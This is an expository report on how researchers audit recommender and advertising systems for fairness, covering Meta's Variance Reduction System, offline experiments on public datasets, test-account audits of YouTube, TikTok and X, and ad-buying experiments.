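*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how the system first calculates each group's share of all recent ad views among the ad's eligible audience, the people who fit the advertiser's criteria. The system then compares these shares with each group's share of the views of this ad. "Variance" here means the smallest share of views that would have to move between groups to make the two sets match. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's recent ad views, but women account for 60 percent of this ad's views, the variance is 10 percent.

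Ads on Meta's platforms compete in an automatic auction each time there is a space to fill. An ad's chance of winning depends on the advertiser's bid, the estimated probability that the user will respond, and a quality score. The Variance Reduction System adjusts the bid. If women have seen too little of a housing ad, for example, it can raise the bid when the next user is likely to be a woman.

A model determines when to make an adjustment. Meta trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for additional views by a group that had seen too little of the ad and penalising it for additional views by a group that had seen too much. Its inputs are a list of numbers that summarises the user and an indication of whether each group has so far seen too little or too much of the ad. They do not include the user's sex or race, so the model presumably learns which patterns in the numbers go with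 each group.

Meta launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023. It extended the system to US job and credit ads later that year, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) by Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights.

### Estimating users' race

To measure these gaps, a company needs to know which group each user belongs to. Twitter could look up politicians' parties in public records, and Meta uses the sex people state on their profiles. Meta does not store its users' race, so it uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding to estimate race from surnames and postcodes.

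The method combines two sets of census figures. Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 40 percent are White, and a postcode area contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 3 in 10,000 of its White residents. Multiplying the figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for White. The probability that a person with this surname and postcode is Black is therefore 0.6 / 1.8, or one third. Meta uses a threshold of 50 percent, so it would count this person as White.

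Wrong guesses about group membership make gaps look smaller. If a fifth of the guesses in each of two groups were wrong, an ad with a real variance of 15 percent would have a measured variance of 9 percent and would meet a 10 percent limit.

Meta also adds random noise to the estimated counts to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a published result reveals almost nothing about any one person. Ad views arrive continuously, so the system adds noise to each batch, which makes the total noisier than if Meta counted everything once at the end.

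### What the outside verifier checked

The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within a variance of 10 percent and of 5 percent. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth such report, covers May to August 2024. The table gives its results for ads with more than 1,000 views.

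| Characteristic | Variance limit | Target share of ads | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated these shares from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. The match confirms the arithmetic but not the totals, because Guidehouse did not have the individual records behind them. Guidehouse also tested the rest of the method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the 50 percent threshold for race, but it accepted the threshold as standard practice.

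Another weakness was that some of the samples Meta used to estimate the make-up of an eligible audience were much smaller than the usual size of about 6,000 users. A sample of 385 users has a margin of error of 5 percentage points, as large as the stricter variance limit. Guidehouse calculated that the small samples could not have changed the verdict, because Meta had exceeded its targets by more than the largest effect those samples could have had.

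### An outside test of the system

An advertiser can turn on Meta's Variance Reduction System by labelling an ad as a housing ad. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this label to test the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf and hair care, labelling one ad in each pair as housing. At $20 per ad, the comparison cost $1,440 in advertising. Public and charitable research grants helped fund the work.

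The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the average results of the ads that used the system, which probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is.

But the ads that used the Variance Reduction System reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average and cost 12 percent more per person reached. In four of six tests with the hair-care ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 equally among four campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex. These generally reached more people in every group than the system did, so fairness does not necessarily reduce reach.

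The settlement covers only housing ads, and Imana and colleagues found signs that the system was weaker for job and credit ads, where Meta uses it voluntarily. When they labelled the hair-care ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its views came from Black users. The share rose to 55 to 60 percent when they labelled it as a job or credit ad, close to the 60 to 65 percent without the system. The comparison used one ad and three audiences, so it is not conclusive.

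Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement's targets. The targets count views, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by sex. They also count every ad equally, whatever its size. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19 percent received 79 percent of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81 percent target for race while leaving most views unadjusted. The researchers do not present evidence that Meta has done this.

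### What engineers say about fairness work

Published studies show what a company can do when it decides to investigate, but little about what companies ordinarily do. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies, each serving more than a billion customers a year. The interviews took place over three weeks in 2022 and lasted 45 minutes to an hour.

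All 11 interviewees spent at most 10 percent of their time, or half a day a week, on fairness. They spent more than half of their time building and testing models. Some wanted more time for fairness but understood why their managers put other measures first. Every company had a fairness team, but it typically became involved only once a model was running with real users, when changes were harder to make. Most interviewees could choose whether to follow its advice.

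Engineers mostly improvised their fairness measures, starting from earlier projects or their own intuition, and typically wrote more than five new ones per project. Half had trouble reusing colleagues' measures because nobody had documented them properly. Engineers also found academic measures hard to adapt, partly because many are designed for a few groups, while a platform may have thousands. They could not test everything in advance because a recommender's effects depend on how people respond to it.

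The engineers spoke much more favourably of legal teams, which joined projects early and told them clearly which data they could use. Several wanted equally clear guidance on fairness. One said of the fairness team, "Their feedback could be something I agree with, but I cannot solve."

Yan and colleagues do not claim that these experiences are typical. People who agree to an interview about fairness probably care about it more than most, and they may have spoken cautiously for fear of revealing company secrets. The study included nobody from a legal or fairness team, and practices may have changed since 2022.

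### The case for in-house audits, and its limits

No outsider could have carried out Twitter's study without the company's cooperation. In-house auditors can follow millions of real users for years without sending personal data to anyone else. They can also repeat a test cheaply whenever the model changes, as LinkedIn does with its toolkit. Above all, they can fix the problems they find. Imana and colleagues showed that splitting an advertising budget worked better than Meta's method, but only Meta can split the budget this way for every housing ad.

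These advantages depend on the company wanting to know the answer and being willing to publish it. Twitter published an awkward result, so in-house research is not always public relations. But readers cannot tell how many other studies a company has run, or whether it withheld the worst results. Meta published its figures because a settlement required it to, and the tests on job and credit ads suggest that a voluntary commitment may be weaker than a settlement.

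Companies have a reason not to test their systems for unfairness, because a court might ask for an unwelcome result. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies may avoid such tests where the law does not require them. The praise for legal teams from the engineers they interviewed is consistent with this finding. The engineers were describing clear rules on data, and clear legal advice can still discourage an investigation.

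In-house teams are also easy to cut. In 2021, Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team said its mission was to find out why patterns like the political gap occurred and to reduce any unfairness. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off nearly all of the team. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team a year later and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. A company that makes such cuts keeps its logs and computers but loses people who know which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

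Public reporting can stop just as easily. Meta said in December 2023 that it would post the verifier's reports on its website on an ongoing basis, but by July 2026 it had not updated that page since. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, all from 2023 and 2024. The department says the agreement provided for court oversight and regular reviews until June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended that period, Meta no longer has to show a reviewer how evenly it delivers housing ads.

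Some platforms have since published more about how their systems work, including X's code and Meta's description of Instagram's Explore page. This material helps an auditor plan a test, but measuring a gap between groups still requires data on what the system showed to whom.

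## University experiments on public datasets

University researchers rarely have access to a live platform's logs or models, so most work with a dataset that a platform or research group has released, usually a record of what people watched, bought or rated. They build their own recommenders, test them on this record and compare the results for different groups. Researchers call this an offline experiment because no user sees the recommendations.

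*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 70 percent of published recommender studies rely on offline evaluation. Fairness research seems to depend on it even more. Among 83 technical papers on fairness, Deldjoo and colleagues found six that involved people and three that reported tests on a live system. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023) reviews methods for making recommendations fairer to users, and none of the studies it covers tested its method online.

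### How an offline experiment works

The researcher splits the record of people's choices in two, trains a recommender on one part and tests how well it predicts the other. Often the researcher hides the last item each person chose. The recommender then ranks items for each person, and it scores a hit if the hidden item is in the top ten. If the dataset includes each person's gender, the researcher can test user-side fairness by comparing the hit rates for women and men.

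*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) describes one such experiment, on a language model trained to make recommendations. The hit rates of the two gender groups differed by 0.45 percentage points. Balancing the training data by gender widened the gap to 1.21 points and lowered the overall hit rate from 12.47 to 11.32 percent. Balancing by age narrowed the gap between age groups and largely preserved accuracy. Researchers can test such remedies offline without making anyone's recommendations worse.

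The result can depend heavily on how the researcher splits the data into training and test sets. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard method on viewing records from the Russian social network VK. On a measure of ranking accuracy from 0 to 1, the method scored 0.066 with a random split, but 0.026 when trained on earlier weeks and tested on a later one. A random split lets a recommender train on views that happened after the ones it is tested on, so it can learn, for instance, which new videos will become popular. Recommending the most popular videos to everyone scored nine times as high with the random split as with the split by time.

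Readers often cannot check for this problem. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) examined 50 papers from the reproducibility track of RecSys, a leading conference on recommender systems. Eleven used random splits, and 29 did not report what kind of split they used.

### The datasets

MovieLens, a film-rating site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, released its first dataset in 1998. Later MovieLens datasets are much larger, but Vassøy and Langseth note that only the two small ones, with 100,000 and 1 million ratings, include users' gender, age and occupation. Since about 2022, the largest releases have come from commercial platforms. The table draws mainly on figures from Poslavsky and colleagues and from *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset from the Russian company Yandex's music service.

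| Dataset | Source of the data | Year | Users | Items | Interactions | Demographic fields and other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | University of Minnesota | 2003 | 6,040 | 3,700 | 1 million | Gender, age, occupation |
| MovieLens-32M | University of Minnesota | 2024 | 201,000 | 88,000 | 32 million | No demographic fields |
| KuaiRec | Kuaishou (short videos) | 2022 | 7,200 | 10,700 | 12.5 million | Includes a smaller set of users and videos with nearly every response recorded |
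| KuaiRand | Kuaishou | 2022 | 27,000 | 32 million | 322 million | Likes, comments and complaints, but no ranking scores |
| Yambda-5B | Yandex (music) | 2025 | 1 million | 9.4 million | 4.8 billion | No demographic fields, but marks plays that came from recommendations |
| VK-LSVD | VK (short videos) | 2025 | 10 million | 19.6 million | 40.8 billion | Gender, age, location |

Even the largest of these datasets is small compared with the data a production system trains on. ByteDance's live-streaming recommender, described earlier, trains on 17 billion records a day. At that rate, VK-LSVD amounts to less than two and a half days of data and MovieLens-1M to about five seconds. Kuaishou has more than 300 million daily users, according to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), so the 27,000 people in KuaiRand equal about one in 11,000 of them.

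For a fairness test, the number of people in each group matters more than the number of records. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* still used MovieLens-1M in June 2026, and reports that it has 4,331 men and 1,709 women. With one hidden item per person and a hit rate of about 12 percent, the smallest gap a test can reliably detect between these groups is about 2.6 percentage points, by the standard sample-size formula. A real gap of 1.21 points, like the one that appeared after gender balancing, would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. If VK-LSVD's users are evenly split by gender, a test on that dataset can detect a gap as small as 0.06 points.

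VK-LSVD is therefore a big improvement for research on user-side fairness, and Poslavsky and colleagues encourage researchers to use it for that. It records which videos VK showed people, so an outsider could compare what women and men saw. But VK removed all text, images and sound, leaving only a list of 64 numbers to describe each video. An auditor could find that women and men saw different kinds of video without learning whether one kind was about careers and the other about cookery. The dataset identifies creators only by anonymous numbers, so an auditor cannot use it to tell whether female creators get less attention than male ones.

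Other recent releases include AL-GR, from a Chinese shopping platform, which covers 131 million users and 14 billion interactions, according to *Semantic Trimming and Auxiliary Multi-step Prediction for Generative Recommendation* (2026). T-ECD, from the Russian company T-Tech, has 135 billion interactions, but Poslavsky and colleagues point out that they are synthetic. For a 2026 competition, Kuaishou released records that link each anonymous user's activity across videos, shopping, advertisements and live streams (*KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026*, 2026).

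ToutiaoRec, a three-day sample from the Chinese news app Toutiao, may be the most useful public dataset for provider-side audits. For each request, it includes the items the user saw, their rankings at every stage of the system, and a sample of items the user did not see (*Not All Candidates are Created Equal* (2026)). Most public datasets cover only one stage. With records like these, a researcher who could identify a group's posts could check whether they disappear before the final ranking.

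### Mostly films, seldom jobs

Mancino and colleagues found that 517 papers published between 2001 and 2024 used 270 datasets, 46 percent of which appeared in only one paper. Some were private or available only on request, and others had dead links. Films, a subject where unfairness does relatively little harm, accounted for 361 of the 1,497 uses, compared with 45 for online video, 27 for news and seven for advertising and marketing.

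Deldjoo and colleagues found that more than a third of the fairness papers they reviewed used MovieLens, sometimes in versions without demographic data. Researchers who lack such data often define groups by behaviour instead, such as active and inactive users, or popular and unpopular films. Deldjoo and colleagues doubt that a gap between such groups is always unfair. A film may be unpopular because it is bad, and a system has less data on people who rarely use it.

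Vassøy and Langseth counted 27 studies that used MovieLens and eight that used data from the music site Last.fm. No other dataset appeared in more than four studies. Only two datasets recorded users' race or nationality. One came from a speed-dating experiment, and the other came from a mathematics-learning site and is not public. The only job-recommendation dataset they list is not public either, and a Facebook dataset on students' choice of degree is no longer available.

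Vassøy and Langseth suggest that privacy is an important reason for the shortage. Researchers have shown that people in supposedly anonymous datasets can sometimes be identified, and adding race or religion makes a leak more harmful. A platform that leaves these fields out of a public dataset protects its users but also prevents outsiders from using the data to check whether it treats some groups worse than others.

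Researchers can partly get round this with recommenders based on language models, because they can describe an imaginary user to the model. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) describes tests that vary the user's profile while keeping the available items the same. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) applies a similar idea to real book, film and game histories from datasets without demographic information. Such tests can show whether a model responds to a stated gender or ethnicity, but not whether real women and men, whose histories differ, get recommendations of equal quality.

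### Whether newer methods are really better

A paper that proposes a new recommender usually compares it with older ones. The comparison is misleading if the researchers spend weeks adjusting the settings of their own method but leave the older ones on default settings. Said and Bellogín cite several studies in which comparisons with weak or poorly tuned methods created a false impression of progress. To avoid this, *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) systematically tuned all the traditional methods before comparing them with newer ones that try to infer what a user wants.

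Ploshkin and colleagues' results on Yandex's music data show that a simple recommendation method can be more accurate than a neural network when there is less data. The simple method recommends tracks similar to those a person has already played. The neural network, SASRec, is newer and processes a person's listening history in order. With data from 10,000 users, the simple method scored 22 percent higher on the accuracy of its top 100 recommendations, but with data from 100,000 users, SASRec scored 15 percent higher. They report no result for the simple method on the full dataset of a million users.

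A university that tested both methods only on the smallest version could therefore recommend the wrong one to a large platform. Researchers often shrink datasets further. A later version of *Large-scale Benchmarks for Multimodal Recommendation with Ducho* (2024) filtered Yandex's 10,000-user sample to 4,153 users and 97,086 interactions, about 0.2 percent of the sample's interactions. The filtering was partly meant to keep a large set of experiments feasible.

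A "fair" recommender may also appear to lose no accuracy because the ordinary recommender it is compared with was badly tuned. Vassøy and Langseth found that researchers seldom compared their fairness methods with one another, so it is hard to tell which methods work best. The reproducibility papers have not solved this problem, since Said and Bellogín found that those papers used fairness measures only sporadically.

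### What past records leave out

People who quit a platform because its recommendations are poor may be missing from its datasets, as they are from surveys of its users. Yambda includes only people who used Yandex's music service at least ten times in the first ten months and at least once afterwards, so it omits anyone who quit during those ten months. Many researchers then remove the least active of the remaining users, because they provide little data for training a recommender.

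Most records also show only how people responded to what the old system offered. In Yambda, 49 percent of plays came from Yandex's own recommendations. Suppose the old system never showed a new singer's songs, and the dataset contains no plays of them. A fairer recommender might put those songs in many people's top ten, but the experiment would count each of these recommendations as a miss. The test therefore favours recommenders that repeat the old system's choices, which is a serious flaw when the purpose is to find out whether those choices were unfair.

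Two datasets from the video app Kuaishou, KuaiRand and KuaiRec, reduce this problem. For KuaiRand, Kuaishou showed users some randomly chosen videos. One part of KuaiRec records how a subset of users responded to almost every video in a subset of the catalogue. But neither dataset shows how much attention creators normally get. KuaiRand includes neither Kuaishou's ranking scores nor the order of its recommendations, so a researcher who wants to estimate exposure from rank has to rank the videos with their own recommender first, and the estimate then describes that recommender rather than Kuaishou's.

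A fixed record also cannot show the feedback loop between recommendations and clicks. Only 16 of the papers that Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed considered changes over time. Researchers can simulate the loop by programming artificial users to respond to each new set of recommendations. But the result depends on assumptions about behaviour, such as how quickly people lose interest in a singer they keep hearing, and an old dataset may not contain enough information to check those assumptions.

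Finally, offline data cannot show a company how people will react to a remedy. Deldjoo and colleagues describe a study of job recommendations in which an algorithm reduced bias without reducing measured accuracy, but people who were asked to judge the results preferred the original recommendations. This does not prove that the remedy was wrong, since people may prefer jobs that fit a stereotype.

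### Whether the capacity is concentrated

Computing does not seem to be the main obstacle to this kind of research. According to an analysis cited in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (2026), the average full paper at the 2023 RecSys conference used about 6,854 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $1,400, not counting the computers. Studies using deep learning needed about eight times as much energy as those using traditional methods. VK offers small samples of its dataset that researchers can analyse on a personal workstation.

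Public and non-commercial funders can afford such work. The Algorithms, Data & Democracy project paid for all of Rampisela's doctorate on fairness measures. Norway's research council and the partners of a research centre helped fund Vassøy and Langseth's survey. Public money also supports some company research. Russia's economy ministry helped fund the VK-LSVD paper, and three of its four authors work for VK.

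Control of the data is much more concentrated. University researchers compiled datasets of 1 billion, 2 billion and 27 billion plays from Last.fm, but Ploshkin and colleagues report that none of them is now available. Licensing restrictions block public access to the two smaller ones, which included demographic data. Outsiders can still collect data on a large scale by copying it from web pages, as was done for MicroLens, a dataset with 34.5 million users. But MicroLens records only the comments people posted, not what they watched or skipped. Researchers depend on platforms to release detailed viewing records.

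The share of the research done by companies is harder to estimate, because Said and Bellogín classified papers by their datasets, methods and shared code, but not by their authors' employers. Counts of company authors across AI would not settle the question either, because language model research has different costs and funding. Deldjoo and colleagues' 83 technical papers include only three live tests, which suggests that universities and companies differ most in their access to users. Even if a university copies a platform's method, it cannot give half of the platform's customers a different feed.

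Small experiments and theory can produce ideas that large companies use. Researchers outside LinkedIn published an algorithm that ranks candidates from two groups. It keeps a separate list for each group, ordered by relevance, and fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it checks whether the protected group has had enough places. If not, it picks that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise, it picks the best remaining candidate from either list. LinkedIn's engineers extended the approach to more than two groups. In a test, the company showed a random half of the recruiters who used its search tool a ranking that represented women and men more evenly.

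Research on fairness measures needs even less data. Rampisela showed by mathematical analysis that some measures have a best or worst score that no real set of recommendations can reach. A company that sets a target on such a measure could miss it however fairly it treats people, regardless of how many users it has.

However, the engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed found academic measures hard to adapt. Even when a company can use a measure, outsiders cannot learn from the measure alone how the company's system scores on it.

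## Tests with automated accounts and purchased ads

An offline experiment can't show how a platform's live system treats people. Outsiders can run controlled experiments on the live system without the platform's permission, either by operating test accounts and recording what the system shows each one, or by buying ads and seeing who receives them.

### How a test-account audit works

The auditor first creates the accounts, each with a name, a date of birth and a location. Platforms make this difficult because spammers do it too. TikTok requires a smartphone to open an account, according to *Hidden struggles of auditing social platforms*, a blog post by the Slovak research institute KInIT. Software that imitates a phone costs less than a real phone, but apps can detect it by checking sensors and identification numbers.

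Next, the auditor gives each account a history, usually by having it watch, like or follow a chosen kind of content. The account then scrolls through its feed while software records every item. Finally, the auditor labels the items, for example as left-leaning or right-leaning, and compares the groups of accounts.

If an audit's "male" accounts watch football and its "female" accounts watch cookery, the system may be responding to what they watch rather than to their sex. To isolate the response to sex, the auditor needs accounts that behave identically and differ only in the sex they give the platform. The large studies of YouTube and TikTok described below varied the accounts' histories instead, so they show how a system treats people with different interests.

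Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Checkbox* that account settings and session length can change an audit's conclusions.

### A hundred thousand browsers on YouTube

In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) avoided creating accounts by not logging in. YouTube also personalises recommendations through cookies, so an automated browser can build up a viewing history without an account. The researchers trained 100,000 browsers, each on one of five political leanings from left to right. Each browser watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each. That adds up to about 83,000 hours of viewing, or more than nine years, although many browsers can run at once.

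The researchers measured a video's political slant by looking at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known liberals and conservatives those people followed, subtracted the liberal count from the conservative count, and divided by the total. A video whose sharers followed 30 liberals and 70 conservatives would score 0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1.

YouTube's homepage recommendations leaned the same way as the videos each browser was trained on. The median slant was −0.25 for browsers trained on left-wing videos, −0.04 for centrist videos and 0.29 for right-wing videos. The right-wing median was further from the centrist median than the left-wing median was.

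The researchers also had each browser follow YouTube's "up next" recommendations for up to 20 steps. The starting videos came equally from the five categories, so each category made up 20 percent of them. By the twentieth step, the right-wing share had risen to about 27 percent for browsers trained on right-wing videos, and the left-wing share had risen to about 26 percent for browsers trained on left-wing videos.

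Haroon and colleagues also conclude that the recommendations became more radical along the way, but the change was small. Among left-wing videos shown to left-wing browsers, the average slant moved from −0.80 to −0.86. With so many browsers, a study can detect differences that few viewers would notice.

The study provides limited evidence about fairness. A system that gives people more of what they watch will show different videos to left-wing and right-wing viewers, and many people would not call that unfair. It is more relevant that the effect was stronger on one side than the other, but that could come from the supply of videos on each side. The browsers also had no declared age or sex, so the study can't show how YouTube responds to either.

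### TikTok during the 2024 US election

A team at New York University Abu Dhabi audited TikTok on real phones. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 usable experiments over 27 weeks. An earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the procedure in detail.

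Each week, the team opened 21 new accounts on 21 Samsung phones. It used software to make the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia, and sent their internet traffic through its own servers in those states. Nine accounts watched up to 400 videos from Democratic channels, nine watched up to 400 from Republican channels, and three watched none. For the next six days, the accounts watched videos that TikTok recommended, pausing for an hour after every ten to avoid detection. At the end of the week, the team reset every phone and started again.

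The accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models labelled the political videos, and the team used the majority label. The models read only transcripts, which were available for 23 percent of the unique videos. This kind of labelling is fast, but according to *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), models that analyse images as well as text often disagree about the same item.

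The team paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and trimmed the longer record in each pair to match the length of the shorter one. Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more content that favoured their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more content that favoured the other side than Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats.

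To test whether the popularity of Republican videos explained the skew, the team calculated what the accounts would have seen if TikTok had chosen videos by likes, comments, shares or followers. The actual skew was larger in every case. But these measures are totals across all viewers. The team did not have TikTok's relevance scores for each user, so it could not test whether the skew matched those scores.

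The Republican training videos came mostly from independent creators and the Democratic ones more often from officeholders, so TikTok's algorithm may have responded partly to style. Because each account lasted a week, the results may not apply to people who have used TikTok for years.

If the exclusions fell evenly, the audit had about 140 usable accounts for each party. That is enough to detect the large gap in the earlier examples, between 10 and 15 percent, but detecting the small one requires 8,900 accounts per group. Other audits are of similar size. For example, *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 accounts around the same election.

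### Children who want videos in Kyrgyz

Test accounts can also address a simpler question of user-side fairness, whether a system serves speakers of one language as well as speakers of another. In Kyrgyzstan, many parents believe that YouTube draws their children towards Russian. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empire Amplifier* with simulated child users. They found that YouTube mostly recommended videos in languages other than Kyrgyz, even to simulated users that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons.

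These simulated children were likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new users with no history. A shortage of Kyrgyz videos does not easily explain why watching Kyrgyz cartoons would lower their share of recommendations, though it could explain a low share overall. The results were similar in the capital, where many people speak Russian, and in a village where few do.

The audit depended on local knowledge. Research assistants at a university in Bishkek identified the languages in 10,741 videos. When the researchers repeated the test in Algeria, YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran, not videos in French. The researchers concluded that they could not interpret this result without knowing what Algerians were worried about.

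### Buying ads to test who sees them

In an ad audit, the auditor supplies the ads and the platform shows them to its real users. The auditor therefore does not need fake users that imitate human behaviour, but learns only how the platform delivers ads.

An advertiser chooses a target audience, and the platform then chooses which members of that audience see the ad. If a job ad reaches more men than women, the platform's algorithm may not be the cause. The advertiser may have targeted men, men may spend more time on the platform, or other advertisers may be bidding more to reach women.

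An auditor who buys the ads controls the targeting. To account for the other explanations, the auditor can run two ads that differ only in content, at the same time and with the same audience and budget. Competition and users' habits should then affect both ads similarly. If one ad still reaches a larger share of women, the likely cause is how the platform matches ads to people.

Imana and colleagues, in their paper on audits with platform support, describe how slowly this research progressed. Latanya Sweeney published the first evidence of biased ad delivery in 2013, and Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues first attributed such bias to the platform's own algorithms in 2019. One of their techniques was to upload random phone numbers as a target audience, to avoid selecting people by any characteristic.

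In 2021, Imana and colleagues controlled for qualifications, because a platform could defend showing a job ad to more men by saying that more men were qualified. They used information about the share of women already working at several companies. Suppose two companies advertise the same warehouse job with the same requirements, but one employs mostly men and the other mostly women. If the first company's ad reaches more men than the second's, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap, which suggests that the algorithm is reproducing the existing make-up of each workforce. Imana and colleagues concluded that the algorithms they tested were discriminatory as well as biased.

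Race is harder to study because platforms may not break down an ad's viewers by race. Auditors have worked around this with public voter records. For example, they can build an audience of Black voters from one area and white voters from another, then use the platform's report of views by area to estimate views by race. People who move or travel make the estimate less accurate. Imana and colleagues object that the people on such lists take part in an experiment without knowing it.

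These methods do not transfer easily. An auditor cannot use data about a company's employees to test housing ads, and many countries do not publish voter records that list people's race. The main burden is therefore the time it takes to design a convincing comparison. The ads can be cheap. Some of the same researchers later spent $1,440 on ads to test Meta's Variance Reduction System.

### Bans, terms of use and who takes the risk

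Test accounts often fail before they produce any data. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that only 323 of 567 attempted experiments were usable. TikTok identified some accounts as bots, and some phones lost their internet connection. The Texas phones were offline for weeks in July and August while nobody was available to fix them. The researchers had planned to continue until after the inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok improved its bot detection after November 11 and the audit ended.

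When a platform bans a test account, the auditor at least knows that something is wrong. KInIT also describes the "shadow ban", in which an account seems to work normally but the platform hides its activity from other users. An auditor may not notice this, and could mistake the feed shown to a suspected bot for the feed an ordinary person would see.

Breaking a platform's terms of use can also have legal consequences. TikTok's terms allowed automated data collection for non-commercial purposes in 2021 but prohibited it for any purpose by the end of 2022. Google's terms have prohibited research through its advertising system without permission, and Spotify once threatened legal action against researchers who had revealed its past use of pirated music.

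In March 2020, a US federal court ruled that researchers do not commit a crime by creating fictitious accounts on job sites to test for discrimination, even if they break the sites' terms. Christian Sandvig, the University of Michigan professor who helped bring the case, considers the ruling too narrow. In a 2021 lecture, he argued that companies can still threaten researchers with lawsuits that would cost too much to defend, even if the researchers would eventually win.

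This risk is greater for junior researchers, whose contracts or visas may expire before a dispute ends. Professors with permanent posts can usually rely on the university's lawyers. University lawyers and ethics committees gain little by approving a risky project, so some researchers go ahead without formal approval and have less protection if a company objects. Sandvig therefore suggests that senior academics do this work. But senior academics are a less varied group than researchers as a whole, and they may not think to ask the questions that matter most to other people.

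Legal risk and technical access also affect which companies researchers examine. Anyone can open a video site and record what it recommends, but a bank's lending model and a government's visa software have no public feed to record. Escher and colleagues note that the vast majority of audits took place in the United States or Western Europe.

It is hard to say how many audits legal risk has prevented, because researchers seldom report the studies they decided not to attempt. Some companies prohibit automated data collection mainly to stop competitors, and their staff have told researchers privately that they do not object to academic studies. But these private assurances are of little use to researchers whose university or journal wants written permission.

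### Accounts driven by language models

Most test accounts follow simple rules. The TikTok accounts, for instance, watched each recommended video for up to ten seconds, whatever it showed. A language model can instead read each post and choose a response that fits a given persona.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. They used census and survey data to write descriptions of 14 imaginary Americans, and planned 80 accounts for each. For every post, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the account's description and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

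For each imaginary person, a quarter of the accounts had a profile that matched the description. The others gave X a different age, sex or location through their date of birth, display name or internet address. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so one account could belong to a 25-year-old and another to a 70-year-old, with both following the same rules of behaviour. This design separates X's response to a person's characteristics from its response to their behaviour. The YouTube and TikTok studies did not attempt this separation.

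Every account used both the personalised feed and the newest-first feed on X. The personalised feed had a 39 percent higher share of toxic posts and a 23 percent higher share of right-leaning posts, while the share of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly. For accounts with left-leaning descriptions, the share of toxic posts was 80 percent higher in the personalised feed, but for right-leaning accounts there was no significant difference. Twitter's in-house study, which measured politicians' reach, also found that personalisation tended to favour the right. Neither study can isolate the effect of ranking.

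Changing the age, sex or location had no average effect that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Within individual descriptions, 26 of 252 comparisons were significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce about 13. X may therefore respond to the same characteristic differently for different kinds of user, with the effects cancelling out on average. Morosini and colleagues treat this as exploratory because they had at most 20 accounts for each combination of description and profile.

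### How realistic the accounts are

The X accounts did not behave much like people. They opened the replies to 57 percent of posts, probably far more than most users do. The time they spent on each post depended on how long GPT-4o took to answer, not on how interesting the post was. If X uses viewing time to rank posts, the accounts sent it misleading information.

Morosini and colleagues reply that comparing profiles does not require perfect imitation. Any oddity in GPT-4o's behaviour applies equally to accounts that appear to be 25 and accounts that appear to be 70, so it should cancel out. This is reasonable as long as X reacts to the oddity in the same way for every profile. The argument is weaker for the comparison between feeds, because the accounts' behaviour affected what X recommended to them.

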